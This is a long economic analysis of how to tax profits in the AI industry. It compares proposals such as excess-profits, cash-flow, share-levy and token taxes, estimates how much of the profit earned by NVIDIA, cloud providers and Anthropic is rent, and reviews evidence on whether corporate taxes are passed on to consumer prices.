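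Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, list the equal treatment of gains and losses as a practical obstacle to taxing rent alone. They also point out that a high return may compensate investors for risk. If the example firm's investors require 12% because demand for its product could collapse, $120m of its $200m profit is the normal return and only $80m is rent. The rate rise then takes $5.6m a year from a new investment of this kind, not $8.4m. Nobody outside the firm can observe the return its investors require, but with expensing and full relief for losses the tax authority doesn't need to know it, because the government shares good and bad outcomes in the same proportion.

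### American law in late 2026

The 2025 tax act, which its sponsors named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, left the federal rate at 21% and cut the amount of profit that the rate applies to. Its rules for the three kinds of cost that matter most to AI firms are:

- **Equipment.** Companies can deduct the full cost at once, permanently. This covers most assets with a tax life of up to 20 years, including chips, servers and cooling machinery. They still deduct the shell of a data centre over 39 years. Congress made a temporary exception for factories.
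- **Research.** Companies can again deduct the cost of research done in the United States at once, after three years in which they had to spread it over five. The rule covers software development, and so much of the cost of developing an AI model. They must still spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years.
- **Interest.** A company can deduct net interest up to 30% of its income before interest, tax and depreciation. For three years before the act, companies had to subtract depreciation first, so heavy investment lowered the limit. Now a company can expense a data centre without losing any of its interest deduction.

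Large corporations also face a minimum tax of 15% on the profits they report to shareholders. This tax could offset some of the benefit of these deductions, but the Treasury has loosened it, most visibly for research costs from earlier years.

American law nearly exempts the normal return on equipment from tax, and goes beyond exemption when companies borrow. It still taxes the normal return on buildings and on the investments of loss-making firms.

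### What the largest AI investors have paid

Corporate tax receipts fell further behind the previous year's as the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, went on. They were $22bn lower after four months, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026), and $58bn lower after seven, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). By August the gap was $89bn, or 23%, according to Fortune (2026). The CBO attributes the fall to larger deductions for investment, which have outweighed growth in profits. Total federal receipts still rose 3% to a record $5.40tn, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Nobody can say exactly how much of the corporate decline comes from AI because, as Faler notes, companies pay in quarterly instalments with little explanation.

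Company accounts show the change more directly. Faler found that Microsoft reported a current tax bill of $2.5bn in July 2026, down from $14.1bn the year before. Amazon's federal income tax fell from $9bn in 2024 to $1.2bn in 2025, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that Thomson Reuters describes. Gardner calculated from annual reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9% of their $315bn in US profits for 2025 in tax (*Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, 2026).

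Part of the $51bn in Gardner's title is tax that the companies will pay later. A company that expenses $100 of servers at a 21% rate pays $16.80 less tax this year than it would if it deducted them over five years. It then pays more tax in the next four years because it has nothing left to deduct, so the delay is worth only about $2.90. While AI spending keeps growing, new deductions replace the old ones and payments stay low. If spending levels off, the companies pay much of the deferred tax. Wamhoff and Gardner also acknowledge in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that some of the breaks existed before the 2025 act.

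A single effective tax rate can be misleading. Meta reported a rate of 2% for the first nine months of 2026, or $1.03bn on $53.5bn of profit. *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026) attributes most of the low rate to an $8.03bn gain from the looser minimum tax, without which the rate would have been about 17%. Meta recorded that gain in the first quarter of 2026, and it partly offset a $15.93bn charge from the third quarter of 2025, when Meta's rate was 87%. Deducting investment at once explains little of the 2%, because the effective rate in company accounts normally includes postponed tax.

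Meta also claimed $6.6bn in research credits from 2023 to 2025. A credit reduces the tax bill directly, so adding one to expensing pushes the user cost below the return investors require. Meta reportedly treated AI data centres as experimental "pilot models" to claim the credit, and seven senators have asked it to justify doing so. Meta says the facilities require real experimentation.

Immediate deduction also reduces what a rate rise would collect in the year of the investment. Suppose the example firm earns $200m and spends $180m of it on new chips. Its taxable profit is $20m, so raising the rate from 21% to 28% brings in an extra $1.4m that year, instead of the $14m it would bring in on the full $200m. The rest arrives later, if the chips turn out to be profitable.

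They don't show who gains from the tax breaks, which depends on whether companies would have built the data centres anyway. Gardner, whom Faler quotes, thinks they would have. If he is right, expensing has mostly handed money to shareholders, because a project expected to earn 30% goes ahead whether the user cost is 8.0% or 8.3%. Only projects close to the margin would respond.

### Which part of profit each proposal would tax

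Proposals for taxing AI profits differ mainly in how they treat the normal return on investment and the profit from investments companies have already made.

| Proposal | Normal return on new investment | Rent | Profit from equipment already bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher general rate, keeping expensing | Mostly exempt for equipment, taxed for buildings | Taxed | Taxed |
| Excess-profits tax | Exempt if the allowance is right | Taxed | Taxed above the allowance |
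| Progressive global corporate tax | Partly taxed at the largest groups | Taxed at the largest groups | Taxed at the largest groups |
| One-off levy paid in shares | Exempt if nobody expects another levy | Half goes to the public | Half goes to the public |
| Cash-flow tax | Exempt, even if the company borrows | Taxed | Taxed |

If Congress kept expensing, a higher general rate would fall mostly on rent and on past investment. Several critics of the AI boom would rather remove expensing. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two proposals to deny it to AI data centres, a July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner and an August paper from Senator Ron Wyden. (Wyden's paper also proposes a tax on data centre revenue, and a House bill would tax tokens, but neither tax depends on profit.) If data centre owners had to deduct chips over five years, the formula gives a user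 cost of 8.3%, or 8.4% if the rate also rose to 28%. The increase is modest, but it would fall on the normal return, so some of it could reach workers, customers and landowners. The Tax Foundation, a research group that supports expensing, argues that Congress should tax the resulting profits instead, and warns that the Warner and Wyden plans could push data centres overseas.

Wamhoff and colleagues, who list repealing expensing for all companies as one option, object that it favours machines over people. In their example, a company pays $500,000 over ten years, either for a machine or to an employee. It can deduct the full cost of the machine at once but the salary only year by year. At an 8% discount rate and a 21% tax rate, the earlier deduction is worth about $29,000. But this advantage depends on the company paying for the machine in instalments. If it pays cash, it deducts the cost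 when it spends the money, as it does with wages. The example is therefore a better argument against deductions on borrowed money than against expensing itself.

An excess-profits tax applies only to profits above an allowance, such as 8% of the money a company has invested. Ramzanali lists a tax on windfall profits among the options for AI. For the example firm, a surcharge of seven points would cost $8.4m a year, whether its equipment is old or new. The government has to choose the allowance. If it allows 8% when investors require 12%, the tax falls partly on their compensation for risk, and if it allows 12% when they require 8%, a third of this firm's rent goes untaxed. It also has to measure the money invested, which is hard for a software company whose research never appears as an asset in its accounts. If companies could still deduct investment at once, the allowance would exempt the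 normal return a second time.

**A progressive global corporate tax** would charge higher rates to the most profitable groups. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* gives the example of OpenAI paying 30% or more on a $100bn profit while a small business pays 20%. The plan would build on existing international rules so that groups couldn't escape the tax by moving their profits. Its supporters present it as a way of capturing rent, but a large profit may contain no rent. The earlier firm with $2,500m of equipment earns $200m and no rent, yet it would fall in the same bracket as the firm that earns $200m of pure rent. Part of the plan counts only profit above 10% of revenue, but this would still reach normal returns, because a data centre operator needs a wide margin to pay the normal return on its buildings and chips. Graduated rates also weaken expensing.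 A company that deducts its equipment at 20% while it is small, and pays 30% once it succeeds, has a user cost of 9.1%.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-off levy on the largest AI companies. They would pay it in newly issued shares, giving a public fund half of each company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who designed the underlying proposal, value the stake at $7tn in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. Wamhoff and colleagues report that the plan would pay every American about $1,000 in the first year.

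No cash leaves the companies, but each existing share is now a claim on half as much. Because a share price reflects all the profits that investors expect, the levy would reach companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which owe no profits tax now. It would take half of the rent, the return on past investment and the quasi-rent built into the price. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to bear most of the levy, which is plausible if it is a surprise and never repeated. The fund would then own half of each later investment and receive half the return, much as the Treasury does under expensing. But the levy could deter investment if founders expect the government to take half of the next successful company too. In the patent race, the winner would keep $250m, each entrant's chance would be worth $25m, and no firm would spend $50m.

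**A cash-flow tax** lets a company immediately deduct everything it buys, including equipment and buildings, but not interest. Korinek and Lockwood present it as the way, in theory, to tax rent alone. When Congress introduces or raises a cash-flow tax, the tax also takes a share of the profit from equipment bought earlier, as in the example firm's $14m. US law already allows much of this treatment for equipment and research. To adopt the full tax, Congress would have to end the deduction for interest, let companies deduct the cost of buildings immediately, and pay companies cash relief for their losses. At a 28% rate, the Treasury would have to send an AI developer $28m for every $100m it lost.

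## How much of the profit from AI is rent?

The Tax Policy Center's figure of 60% for rent's share of the corporate tax base covers all American companies, and research on the question relies mostly on data from before 2014. The share could be higher or lower for AI firms. NVIDIA, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, kept 67 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit in the quarter to 25 October 2026. A company that rents out those chips has to pay for them and the buildings that house them before it earns anything.

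### Where profit above the normal return comes from

Profit above the normal return has several sources, and a tax discourages some of them more than others.

| Source | Example in AI | Does a higher tax discourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | A chip designer whose customers can't easily switch | Hardly |
| Scarce inputs | A building site with a large power connection | No for the land, somewhat for the connection |
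| Intangible assets missing from the accounts | Software and know-how built up over years | Hardly, if the company can deduct the cost at once |
| Luck | Chips designed for video games turn out to suit AI | No, if nobody expected it |
| Reward for past risk | One model developer succeeds where several failed | Yes, if the losers get no tax relief |

*Supernormal Returns*, a Tax Foundation paper by Watson and Muresianu, argues that returns from market power respond least to tax, while returns from innovation and risk-taking still respond. It cites research in which companies spent less on research and produced fewer patents and new products after American states raised corporate taxes. This is weaker evidence about a national tax, because a company can escape a state tax by moving its laboratory to another state.

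Scarce inputs differ in how much a tax on them would change behaviour. Korinek and Lockwood list unique datasets alongside unimproved land and radio spectrum as things that governments can tax without distorting anyone's behaviour. The comparison with land fits data that pile up anyway, such as a hospital's old records, better than data that a company pays to collect. Chips and power connections are scarce only until companies build more, and today's high prices are part of the reason they build.

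NVIDIA's profit shows how hard it is to separate these sources. The company designed its chips for video games and was lucky that they also suited AI. It also took a risk by spending years writing programming tools for those chips before the tools had much of a market. Customers who have built on those tools now find it costly to switch, which gives NVIDIA market power.

### Intangible assets that the accounts leave out

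Economists often measure rent as revenue minus wages, materials and the cost of capital. The cost of capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its user cost, so an error in either number causes an error in the estimate of rent.

The amount of capital is the harder number to measure for a technology company, because accountants usually treat research, software development and staff training as costs for the year rather than assets. Suppose a software company owns $200m of computers and spends $200m a year on new software, which loses a fifth of its original value each year. Its existing software is worth $600m. The company makes $100m a year after all its spending, and its investors require an 8% return.

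| | Counting computers only | Counting software too | Counting software, with 12% required on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $200m | $800m | $800m |
| Normal return | $16m | $64m | $88m |
| Rent | $84m | $36m | $12m |

The profit is the same in every column because the company spends exactly enough each year to replace the software that ages. But the share of that profit that is rent ranges from 84% to 12%, depending on what counts as capital and how risky software is.

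Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, tried to correct for this across the American economy. Investors value many companies at far more than it would cost to replace their equipment and buildings, which should encourage those companies to invest, but investment has been weak. This gap between valuations and investment could reflect rents on physical capital, the value of intangible assets, or rents on those intangible assets. Counting only research as an intangible asset, they attribute about 40% of the gap since 1990 to intangible assets and the rents on them. When they also counted organisational know-how, for publicly traded firms, the intangible part rose to two-thirds of the gap by 2015, and estimated rents, as a share of the value companies add, fell by roughly half.

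Nobody can observe know-how directly, so how far estimated rents fall depends on how much of it a researcher counts. But counting it doesn't make rents disappear. Crouzet and Eberly find that rents on intangible assets are the main reason for the gap in the technology sector. They also find that the parts of manufacturing, technology and healthcare where rents rose generally came to depend more on intangible assets.

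The missing assets matter less for a tax than for judging whether the company has a monopoly. The software company deducts its development costs immediately, so a higher tax rate would barely reduce its incentive to write more software, even in the column where only $12m of its profit is rent.

### Estimates for the corporate tax base

Researchers who study tax returns ask how much less profit the government would have taxed if companies had deducted the full cost of every investment in the year they made it. Suppose that all companies together report $100bn of profit after deducting $60bn for equipment bought in earlier years, and that they buy $85bn of equipment this year. If they had deducted the $85bn instead of the $60bn, they would have reported $75bn. The researchers count the missing $25bn, a quarter of the tax base, as the safe return on capital and the remaining 75% as excess return.

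*Have Excess Returns To Corporations Been Increasing Over Time?* (Power and Frerick, 2016), written at the US Treasury, applied this method to the tax returns of C corporations outside finance and property. The safe return averaged about 40% of the base from 1992 to 2002 and 25% from 2003 to 2013. Among multinationals it fell from around 30% to 15%. Gale and Thorpe present these results alongside six other estimates, by Gentry and Hubbard; Gordon and colleagues; Slemrod; Toder and Rueben; Cronin and colleagues; and Fox.

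| Study | Years covered | Safe return | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentry and Hubbard | 1980s | 40% | 60% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 1995 | 16% | 84% |
| Cronin and colleagues | 1997–2007 | 37% | 63% |
| Slemrod | 2002–03 | 15% | 85% |
| Toder and Rueben | 2004 | 32% | 68% |
| Power and Frerick | 2003–13 | 25% | 75% |
| Fox | 1995–2013 | 4–21% | 79–96% |

The lowest figures come from Fox's *Does Capital Bear the U.S. Corporate Tax After All?* (2020). Fox rebuilt the tax base for every year from 1957 to 2013 and assumed that companies would have behaved the same way under a tax with immediate deductions. From 1995 to 2013, the actual tax raised only about 4% more than that tax would have, or 21% more on cautious assumptions. Fox combined this with a Treasury model that divides the tax much as the Tax Policy Center's does, and concluded that workers bore only 2–10% of it. He considers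 it too extreme to assume that owners bear all the tax on rent, so workers' true share is probably higher.

Much of the spread between studies comes from technical choices. The method works best when investment grows at about the rate of interest. If companies in the $100bn example bought only $50bn of equipment in a recession, the safe return would come out at minus 10%. If they bought $120bn in a boom, it would come out at 60%. Power and Frerick's figure similarly turned negative in 2009, when companies ran down their inventories. The method would probably overstate the safe return in 2026, because AI firms are buying far more equipment than they wear out.

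A bigger problem is that these studies subtract only the return on a safe asset, so what remains includes the normal reward for risk as well as rent. Suppose the safe return is 3% a year and investors want another 5% for risk. If the safe return is 25% of the tax base, then the reward for risk on the same capital is about 42%, which leaves 33% as rent. Gale and Thorpe answer that the reward for risk has been moderate and fairly steady outside recessions. That suggests it didn't cause the rise in excess returns, but it doesn't show what share of those returns it makes up. Watson and Muresianu also dispute that it has been steady, because the gap between safe interest rates and the expected return on shares widened after the 2008 recession.

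They also cite an estimate that puts the normal return at 74% of all returns to capital between 1968 and 2007. That estimate includes businesses outside the corporate sector and companies that made losses, and it subtracts interest and state taxes. By contrast, IMPA, a policy research institute at American University, estimates that excess returns were about 77% of total returns to non-financial corporations from 1995 to 2022. Part of the disagreement is about which businesses to count. Partnerships and landlords owe no corporate tax, so including them does little to show who pays it. The case for including loss-making companies is stronger, because leaving them out makes successful companies' reward for risk look like rent.

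I would not put much weight on any one of these figures for AI firms. Power and Frerick found that the safe return was only about 10–20% of the tax base in information and software from 2011 to 2013, against roughly 60% for utilities. But the largest AI investors of 2026 own many more buildings and machines than software companies did then, which makes them a little more like utilities. Interest rates have also risen since 2021, and falling rates explained about half of the decline in the safe return's share in one version of Power and Frerick's estimate. Permanent expensing lowers that share, since it removes the tax on the safe return from most equipment.

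### Chip designers

NVIDIA is the clearest case of high profits in AI. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 it earned $115.8bn of revenue, about twice as much as a year earlier. It spent about $29bn on making and delivering its products and $9.2bn on research, sales and administration, and kept $77.5bn as operating profit. At that rate, it would make $310bn a year, equal to about 6% of all American corporate profits. *Corporate Profits* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts those at an annual rate of $4.8tn in the second quarter.

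By a rough estimate, the normal return explains little of this profit. If five years of NVIDIA's spending on research, sales and administration, at the current rate, counts as investment and has lost no value, the company has $184bn of intangible capital. If investors require 15% a year on it, the normal return is $28bn, or 9% of operating profit. NVIDIA pays other firms to manufacture its chips, so it needs few factories of its own. Even if its capital is three times as large as this estimate, most of the profit is above the normal return.

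Some of the rest may still be a reward for risk. NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers rose from $279bn to $390bn, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The $390bn equals more than three years of production costs at the current rate, and NVIDIA would have to honour many of these commitments even if demand collapsed.

Raising the tax rate from 21% to 28% would cost NVIDIA about $5.4bn a quarter if the United States taxed all of its profit. This estimate doesn't account for how much of that profit NVIDIA can book abroad.

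### Cloud providers

Cloud providers buy many of those chips and rent out the computing capacity. In the same quarter, NVIDIA sold $60.1bn of data centre products to the very large customers it calls hyperscale. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet publish results for their cloud businesses, but these combine AI with older services such as storage, so outsiders cannot see the profit from AI directly.

A large profit margin would not prove that a provider earns rent. Suppose a provider spends $100m on a data centre, with $80m going on chips and other equipment that last five years and $20m on a building that lasts indefinitely. Its investors require a 10% annual return. To recover its spending and provide that return, it must collect $23.1m a year on top of its running costs. If power, staff and other running costs come to $7m a year, it has to charge $30.1m. Its accounts then show $16m of depreciation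 and $7.1m of operating profit, a margin of 24%, but none of that profit is rent because investors earn only the return they require.

The return on the chips depends heavily on how long they stay useful. At the same prices, it falls from 10% to about 2% if customers stop paying after four years, and rises to about 15% if they keep paying for six. A provider with old chips that customers still want may report high profits, but when it bought them it took the risk that demand would end early.

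Providers can also earn real rent for a while if demand for computing exceeds supply. Some of that rent probably goes to the owners of sites with power connections, because providers bid against each other for those sites.

### Model developers

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3bn, 14 times the figure for the same period of 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company also made a net loss of $80.7bn.

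The loss is a poor measure of the business's performance. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, traces most of it to notes that their holders can convert into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules count the increase as a cost. No cash leaves the company, and a charge like this normally doesn't reduce taxable profit. Without it and several other charges, Anthropic made $1.62bn, or 10% of revenue. Those other charges include pay in shares, which is a real cost to the existing owners, so the 10% figure overstates Anthropic's profitability.

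At 28% instead of 21%, the extra tax on $1.62bn would be about $113m for the half-year, though losses from earlier years would probably reduce it. NVIDIA's extra tax for a single quarter would be almost 50 times as large. Anthropic's taxable profit could also disappear if it buys enough of its own chips, because it could deduct their cost at once. It spent only $482m on equipment and other capital items in the half-year because it mostly rents capacity, but Tully reports that it is starting to buy some chips.

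Anthropic has also signed contracts worth $630bn for computing capacity from suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and it cannot cancel about 70% of that amount. If its revenue keeps growing, its profits will look very large relative to the little equipment it owns. But those profits are hard to call pure rent, because Anthropic took the risk of owing this money even if its revenue stalled.

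### AI-deploying firms

Most firms that deploy AI buy a service that their competitors can buy too. In the earlier example, AI saved an insurer $50m a year, of which $30m went in fees and $20m stayed as profit. Suppose the insurer first spent $35m reorganising its claims department, and its rivals adopt the same system after two years. The insurers can then cut premiums to win customers, and competition removes the $20m annual profit. The first insurer has earned $40m over the two years after spending $35m. Almost all of that profit was a quasi-rent, and the lasting gain went to people who buy insurance.

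The timing also makes evidence on AI's effect on profits hard to interpret. In the year of the reorganisation, the insurer would report that AI had reduced its profit. A year later it would report a large gain on almost no capital, because it never recorded the $35m as an asset. Survey data from either year would lead to the wrong conclusion about rent.

The insurer might keep the $20m if rivals couldn't do the same, for example because they lacked its decades of claims records, or if regulation kept new insurers out. Crouzet and Eberly's results give some idea of where such protection existed before the AI boom. In services, rents explain most of the gap between company values and investment. In consumer businesses, intangible investment explains most of it and rents rose only modestly. In manufacturing, rents fell. A retailer that saves money with AI therefore seems more likely to lose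 the saving to competition than a protected service company. But these are averages across broad sectors, and AI may change which companies are protected.

### How long the profits could last

Customers can compare AI models and switch between them fairly easily, and several developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A customer who can run a model that is almost as good will pay a leading developer only for the difference. The shorter the leader's advantage, the less time it has to recover its costs. If a model costs $10bn to train and rivals match it after a year, the developer must earn $10bn above its running costs in that year to break even.

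The argument that a few developers will dominate the market starts from the same $10bn training cost. That cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so a developer with 100m customers spends $100 per customer, while one with 10m spends $1,000. The larger developer can undercut the smaller one and still make money. Long contracts for computing capacity add to the larger developer's advantage, because a newcomer would have to match them before it had any revenue.

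Competition can't push prices down to running costs for long, because developers couldn't then pay for the next model. So even in a fairly competitive market, profits would look high compared with the cost of serving customers, and those profits would be quasi-rents.

Anthropic's accounts fit the view that customers will pay more than running costs, at least for now. It earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. The number of business customers paying it over $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Competition had not removed the margin by the middle of 2026, but a shortage of computing capacity would produce the same pattern, and a few quarters are too short a period to tell whether a shortage is the cause.

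NVIDIA faces a different threat because some of its hyperscale customers, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips. Hyperscale customers buy 56% of its data centre products. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall slightly in the next quarter, from a very high 74.8% to 71–72%. Its profit is the strongest candidate for durable rent in the AI supply chain, though that rent may last several years rather than several decades. Land with good access to power is another candidate until utilities connect more sites.

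Model developers' profits look mostly like quasi-rents, because the firms took large risks to earn them and must keep spending to stay ahead. Cloud providers' profits look like a normal return plus a temporary premium from scarcity. Firms that deploy AI probably earn the least lasting rent, except those that already had something rivals couldn't copy.

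## Do customers pay through higher prices?

A tax on pure profit probably doesn't lead a company to raise its prices because, as in the earlier argument about rent, it doesn't change which price earns the most. This applies even to a company that earns a large rent, which usually has some control over its prices.

### Why a profits tax leaves the best price alone

Suppose a company sells an AI service and has no competitors. At a price of p dollars it sells 100 − p units a day, and each unit costs $20 to supply, so its daily profit is (p − 20) × (100 − p). Profit is zero at $20, where the company makes nothing on each unit, and at $100, where nobody buys. It is highest halfway between, at $60, where the company sells 40 units and makes $1,600. At $59 or $61 it would make $1,599.

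A 28% profits tax leaves the firm $1,152 at a price of $60 and $1,151.28 at $59 or $61, so $60 is still the most profitable price. Even at a 99% rate, the firm would keep $16.00 at $60 and $15.99 at $59 or $61.

A 10% levy on revenue works differently because the company can't subtract its costs first. It keeps 90 cents of each dollar customers pay, so it needs a price of $22.22 to cover the $20 cost. Its best price is halfway between $22.22 and $100, which is $61.11. A charge of $5 per unit raises the cost to $25 and the best price to $62.50.

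| | Best price | Units sold | Tax collected | Profit after tax | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $60.00 | 40 | – | $1,600 | – |
| 28% profits tax | $60.00 | 40 | $448 | $1,152 | $0 |
| 10% levy on revenue | $61.11 | 38.9 | $238 | $1,361 | $44 |
| $5 charge per unit | $62.50 | 37.5 | $188 | $1,406 | $97 |

The last column counts both the extra money customers pay and the value of the purchases they give up. A profits tax of about 15% would raise the same $238 as the revenue levy and leave the company almost exactly as well off as the levy would, but customers would lose nothing.

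How much of a levy customers pay depends on how they respond to prices. If each 1% rise in price always reduced the company's sales by about 1.5%, its most profitable price without tax would again be $60. The 10% levy would then raise the price to $66.67, so customers would pay all of it. The $5 charge would raise the price to $75, an increase of three times the charge. A profits tax would still leave the price at $60.

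### Taxes on tokens and revenue

Most of the new taxes that politicians and executives have suggested for AI fall on sales or usage. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several, including a federal charge per token proposed by the investor Mark Cuban, a 10% surcharge on token bills proposed by Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, and a 3% levy on revenue from model use proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Cuban's and Weinberg's plans are both called token taxes, but Cuban's is a charge per unit, like the $5 in the example, while Weinberg's is a levy on revenue. Amodei's 3% levy would raise the example company's price by 31 cents.

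A fixed charge per token also becomes a heavier tax as token prices fall. Wossnig cites one critic, Dave Friedman, who objects that token prices have been falling roughly 200-fold a year. A charge of 10 cents on a $1 batch of tokens is a 10% tax, but once the price of the batch falls to half a cent, the same charge is 20 times the price.

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on tokens and digital services sold to consumers because they regard them as taxes on consumption, which implies that they expect customers to pay. They would exempt business buyers, since the tax can otherwise build up along a chain of companies. For example, a 3% levy on each of three successive sales adds nearly 10% to the final price if every seller passes it on in full and adds little value. Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working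 paper, that broad taxes collected where customers live distort less than some taxes on gross revenue.

### How companies passed on digital services taxes

Digital services taxes are the closest thing to a test of a revenue levy on large technology companies. Between 2020 and early 2021, France, Italy and Spain began collecting 3% of the largest digital firms' revenue from services such as online marketplaces, and the United Kingdom began collecting 2%.

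In *Navigating the Amazon*, Langenmayr and Muddasani compare the fees Amazon charges outside sellers for storing, packing and delivering their goods in France, Spain, Italy and the UK with those in Germany, which had no digital services tax. In the 2026 version, they conclude that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax in most countries, whereas a June 2025 version put the average increase at about half the tax. The average moves around because the estimates vary by country. In the 2025 version, fees rose by 2.5% in France, 2.4% in Spain and 6.8% in the UK, while Italy's estimated 1.6% rise was not distinguishable from zero. The UK's 2% tax is unlikely to explain the whole increase there, since Amazon's 2021 price list attributed only a 2% surcharge to it.

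Langenmayr and Muddasani compared the prices of identical products sold on Amazon by outside sellers, whose fees the tax covers, and by Amazon itself, whose direct sales it doesn't. After the taxes began, the outside sellers' prices rose by 0.8–2.6% relative to Amazon's. As a check, the researchers looked at France and Spain, where the law fixes the prices of new books, and found no effect on books but a clear one on everything else.

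Prices rose by more than the tax. Michel's *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus*, an article critical of these taxes, cites a newer estimate from the same researchers that consumers in France, Spain and the UK bore between 1.50 and 2.50 euros or pounds for each one the tax raised. In theory, a tax can raise prices by more than its own amount, as the $5 charge that raised a price by $15 shows, but sellers who round their prices up could also produce this result. Tsai's *Incidence of Platform Fees* (2021) found that only about 45% of two other increases in Amazon's seller fees reached consumers. Amazon itself probably bore little of the tax, but how the rest was divided between sellers and shoppers is less certain.

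Other companies add the tax to their bills. Michel reports that Google adds surcharges to advertisers' invoices that closely follow each country's tax rate, and that Meta, after absorbing the taxes for years, set its own "location fees" to start on 1 July 2026. Advertisers may not bear all of the tax, though, because they bid for space in auctions and can bid less if they know a surcharge is coming.

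EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* gives a reason why a levy might not raise the price of some digital services. Once a platform exists, serving another customer may cost almost nothing. If the example company's unit cost were zero, its best price would be $50 with or without the 10% levy, because a tax on its revenue would be a tax on its profit. This reasoning fits a search engine better than an AI model, which uses chips and electricity each time it answers.

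### When a profits tax does raise prices

The result for the monopolist holds only if the tax falls entirely on rent. Suppose $8 of its $20 unit cost is the return investors require on its equipment, and the company can't deduct that $8. To leave investors with $8 per unit after tax, it must earn $10.13 before tax at a 21% rate and $11.11 at 28%. Raising the rate from 21% to 28% therefore raises the company's most profitable price from $61.06 to $61.56. Customers pay part of the tax because it now falls partly on a cost.

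Prices can also rise because a tax keeps competitors out. If a second company entered the market and each chose how much to sell given what the other was selling, the price would settle at $46.67 and each would make $711 a day before tax. If the newcomer's investors required $540 a day on the money they put in, and the newcomer couldn't deduct its investment, it would enter at a 21% tax rate, keeping $562 a day after tax. At 28% it would keep only $512, so it would stay out and the price would remain $60. If it could deduct the full investment immediately, its investors would need only $389 a day at the 28% rate, and it would enter.

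The third exception is innovation. If a tax on the profits from a successful product keeps developers from trying to create it, as in the patent example, customers get a better or cheaper product later or not at all. Price studies can't measure this loss because they can only track products that exist.

### What happened to prices in shops and at petrol stations

Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2023), in *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices*, linked the prices of individual barcoded products to the corporate taxes of American states. A state might raise its tax because its economy is booming, and the boom would push up local prices anyway. The study therefore used goods sold far from where they were made, because their prices can respond to the maker's tax without reflecting the maker's local economy.

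One study found that when the share of profit a company keeps after tax falls by 1%, its prices rise by 0.24%. Prices didn't respond at firms whose owners pay personal income tax instead of corporate tax, which supports the view that the tax caused the change. If the estimate applied to a rise in the federal corporate tax rate from 21% to 28%, companies that pay the tax would raise their prices by about 2%.

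Baker and colleagues conclude that more than 40% of the burden may fall on consumers. Their estimate has varied between drafts, from 41% in 2019 to 31% in March 2020, when they estimated a price response of 0.17% instead of 0.24%. In the 2020 draft they found larger effects for cheaper items and for products that low-income households buy, so even a 31% share would matter for how the tax burden is distributed.

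German municipalities set their own business tax rates and change them often, so researchers have many tax changes to study. In *Market Power and the Heterogeneous Pass-through of Corporate Taxes to Consumer Prices*, Dedola, Osbat and Reinelt (2025) used 1,058 changes between 2013 and 2017 that affected 4,754 makers of food, drink, toiletries and similar goods. They looked only at prices in shops outside the maker's own region. A one-percentage-point increase in the tax raised prices by about 0.3% within a year, and prices stayed higher for the three years they were tracked. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the tax changes among neighbouring municipalities.

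The same product's price rose more in places where it had more market power, as measured by its share of sales, which is the opposite of what a simple monopoly model predicts. The gap between the top and bottom tenths by share was more than 0.3 percentage points for each point of tax.

In Dedola and colleagues' model, a company with market power raises its price when the profit tax rises because it can deduct wages but not the cost of its capital. If its markup policy and wages stay the same, the price increase is proportional to the share of costs it can't deduct, so a one-point tax rise would lead a company with 30% of its costs in capital to raise its price by about 0.3%. If it could deduct everything, its price wouldn't change. German law is close to the model's assumption, because companies can't deduct the return on shareholders' money and can deduct interest only in part.

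The effect is still surprisingly large. On €100 of sales, a 0.3% price rise brings in 30 cents. If the company earns €10 of taxable profit on those sales, a one-point increase in the tax rate costs it 10 cents, so it would recover three times the extra tax from its customers, less whatever it lost in sales. Either the companies in the sample had much larger taxable profits than this, or the estimate includes the effect of something besides the tax.

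Prices changed much less in the petrol business, which is more competitive. Jacob, Müller and Wulff followed more than 15,000 German petrol stations for five years and compared towns that raised the business tax with towns that didn't. In a 2020 summary, they reported that fuel prices rose by about 0.1 euro cents for each percentage point increase in the tax. In *Do consumers pay the corporate tax?* (2023), they estimated that drivers bore about 64% of the tax. The effect was stronger where stations had fewer ways to reduce their tax bills and where drivers were less sensitive to price. The tax also reduced the number of stations and their scale, much as a tax can keep new firms out of a market. Stations near a border with cheaper foreign fuel didn't raise their prices.

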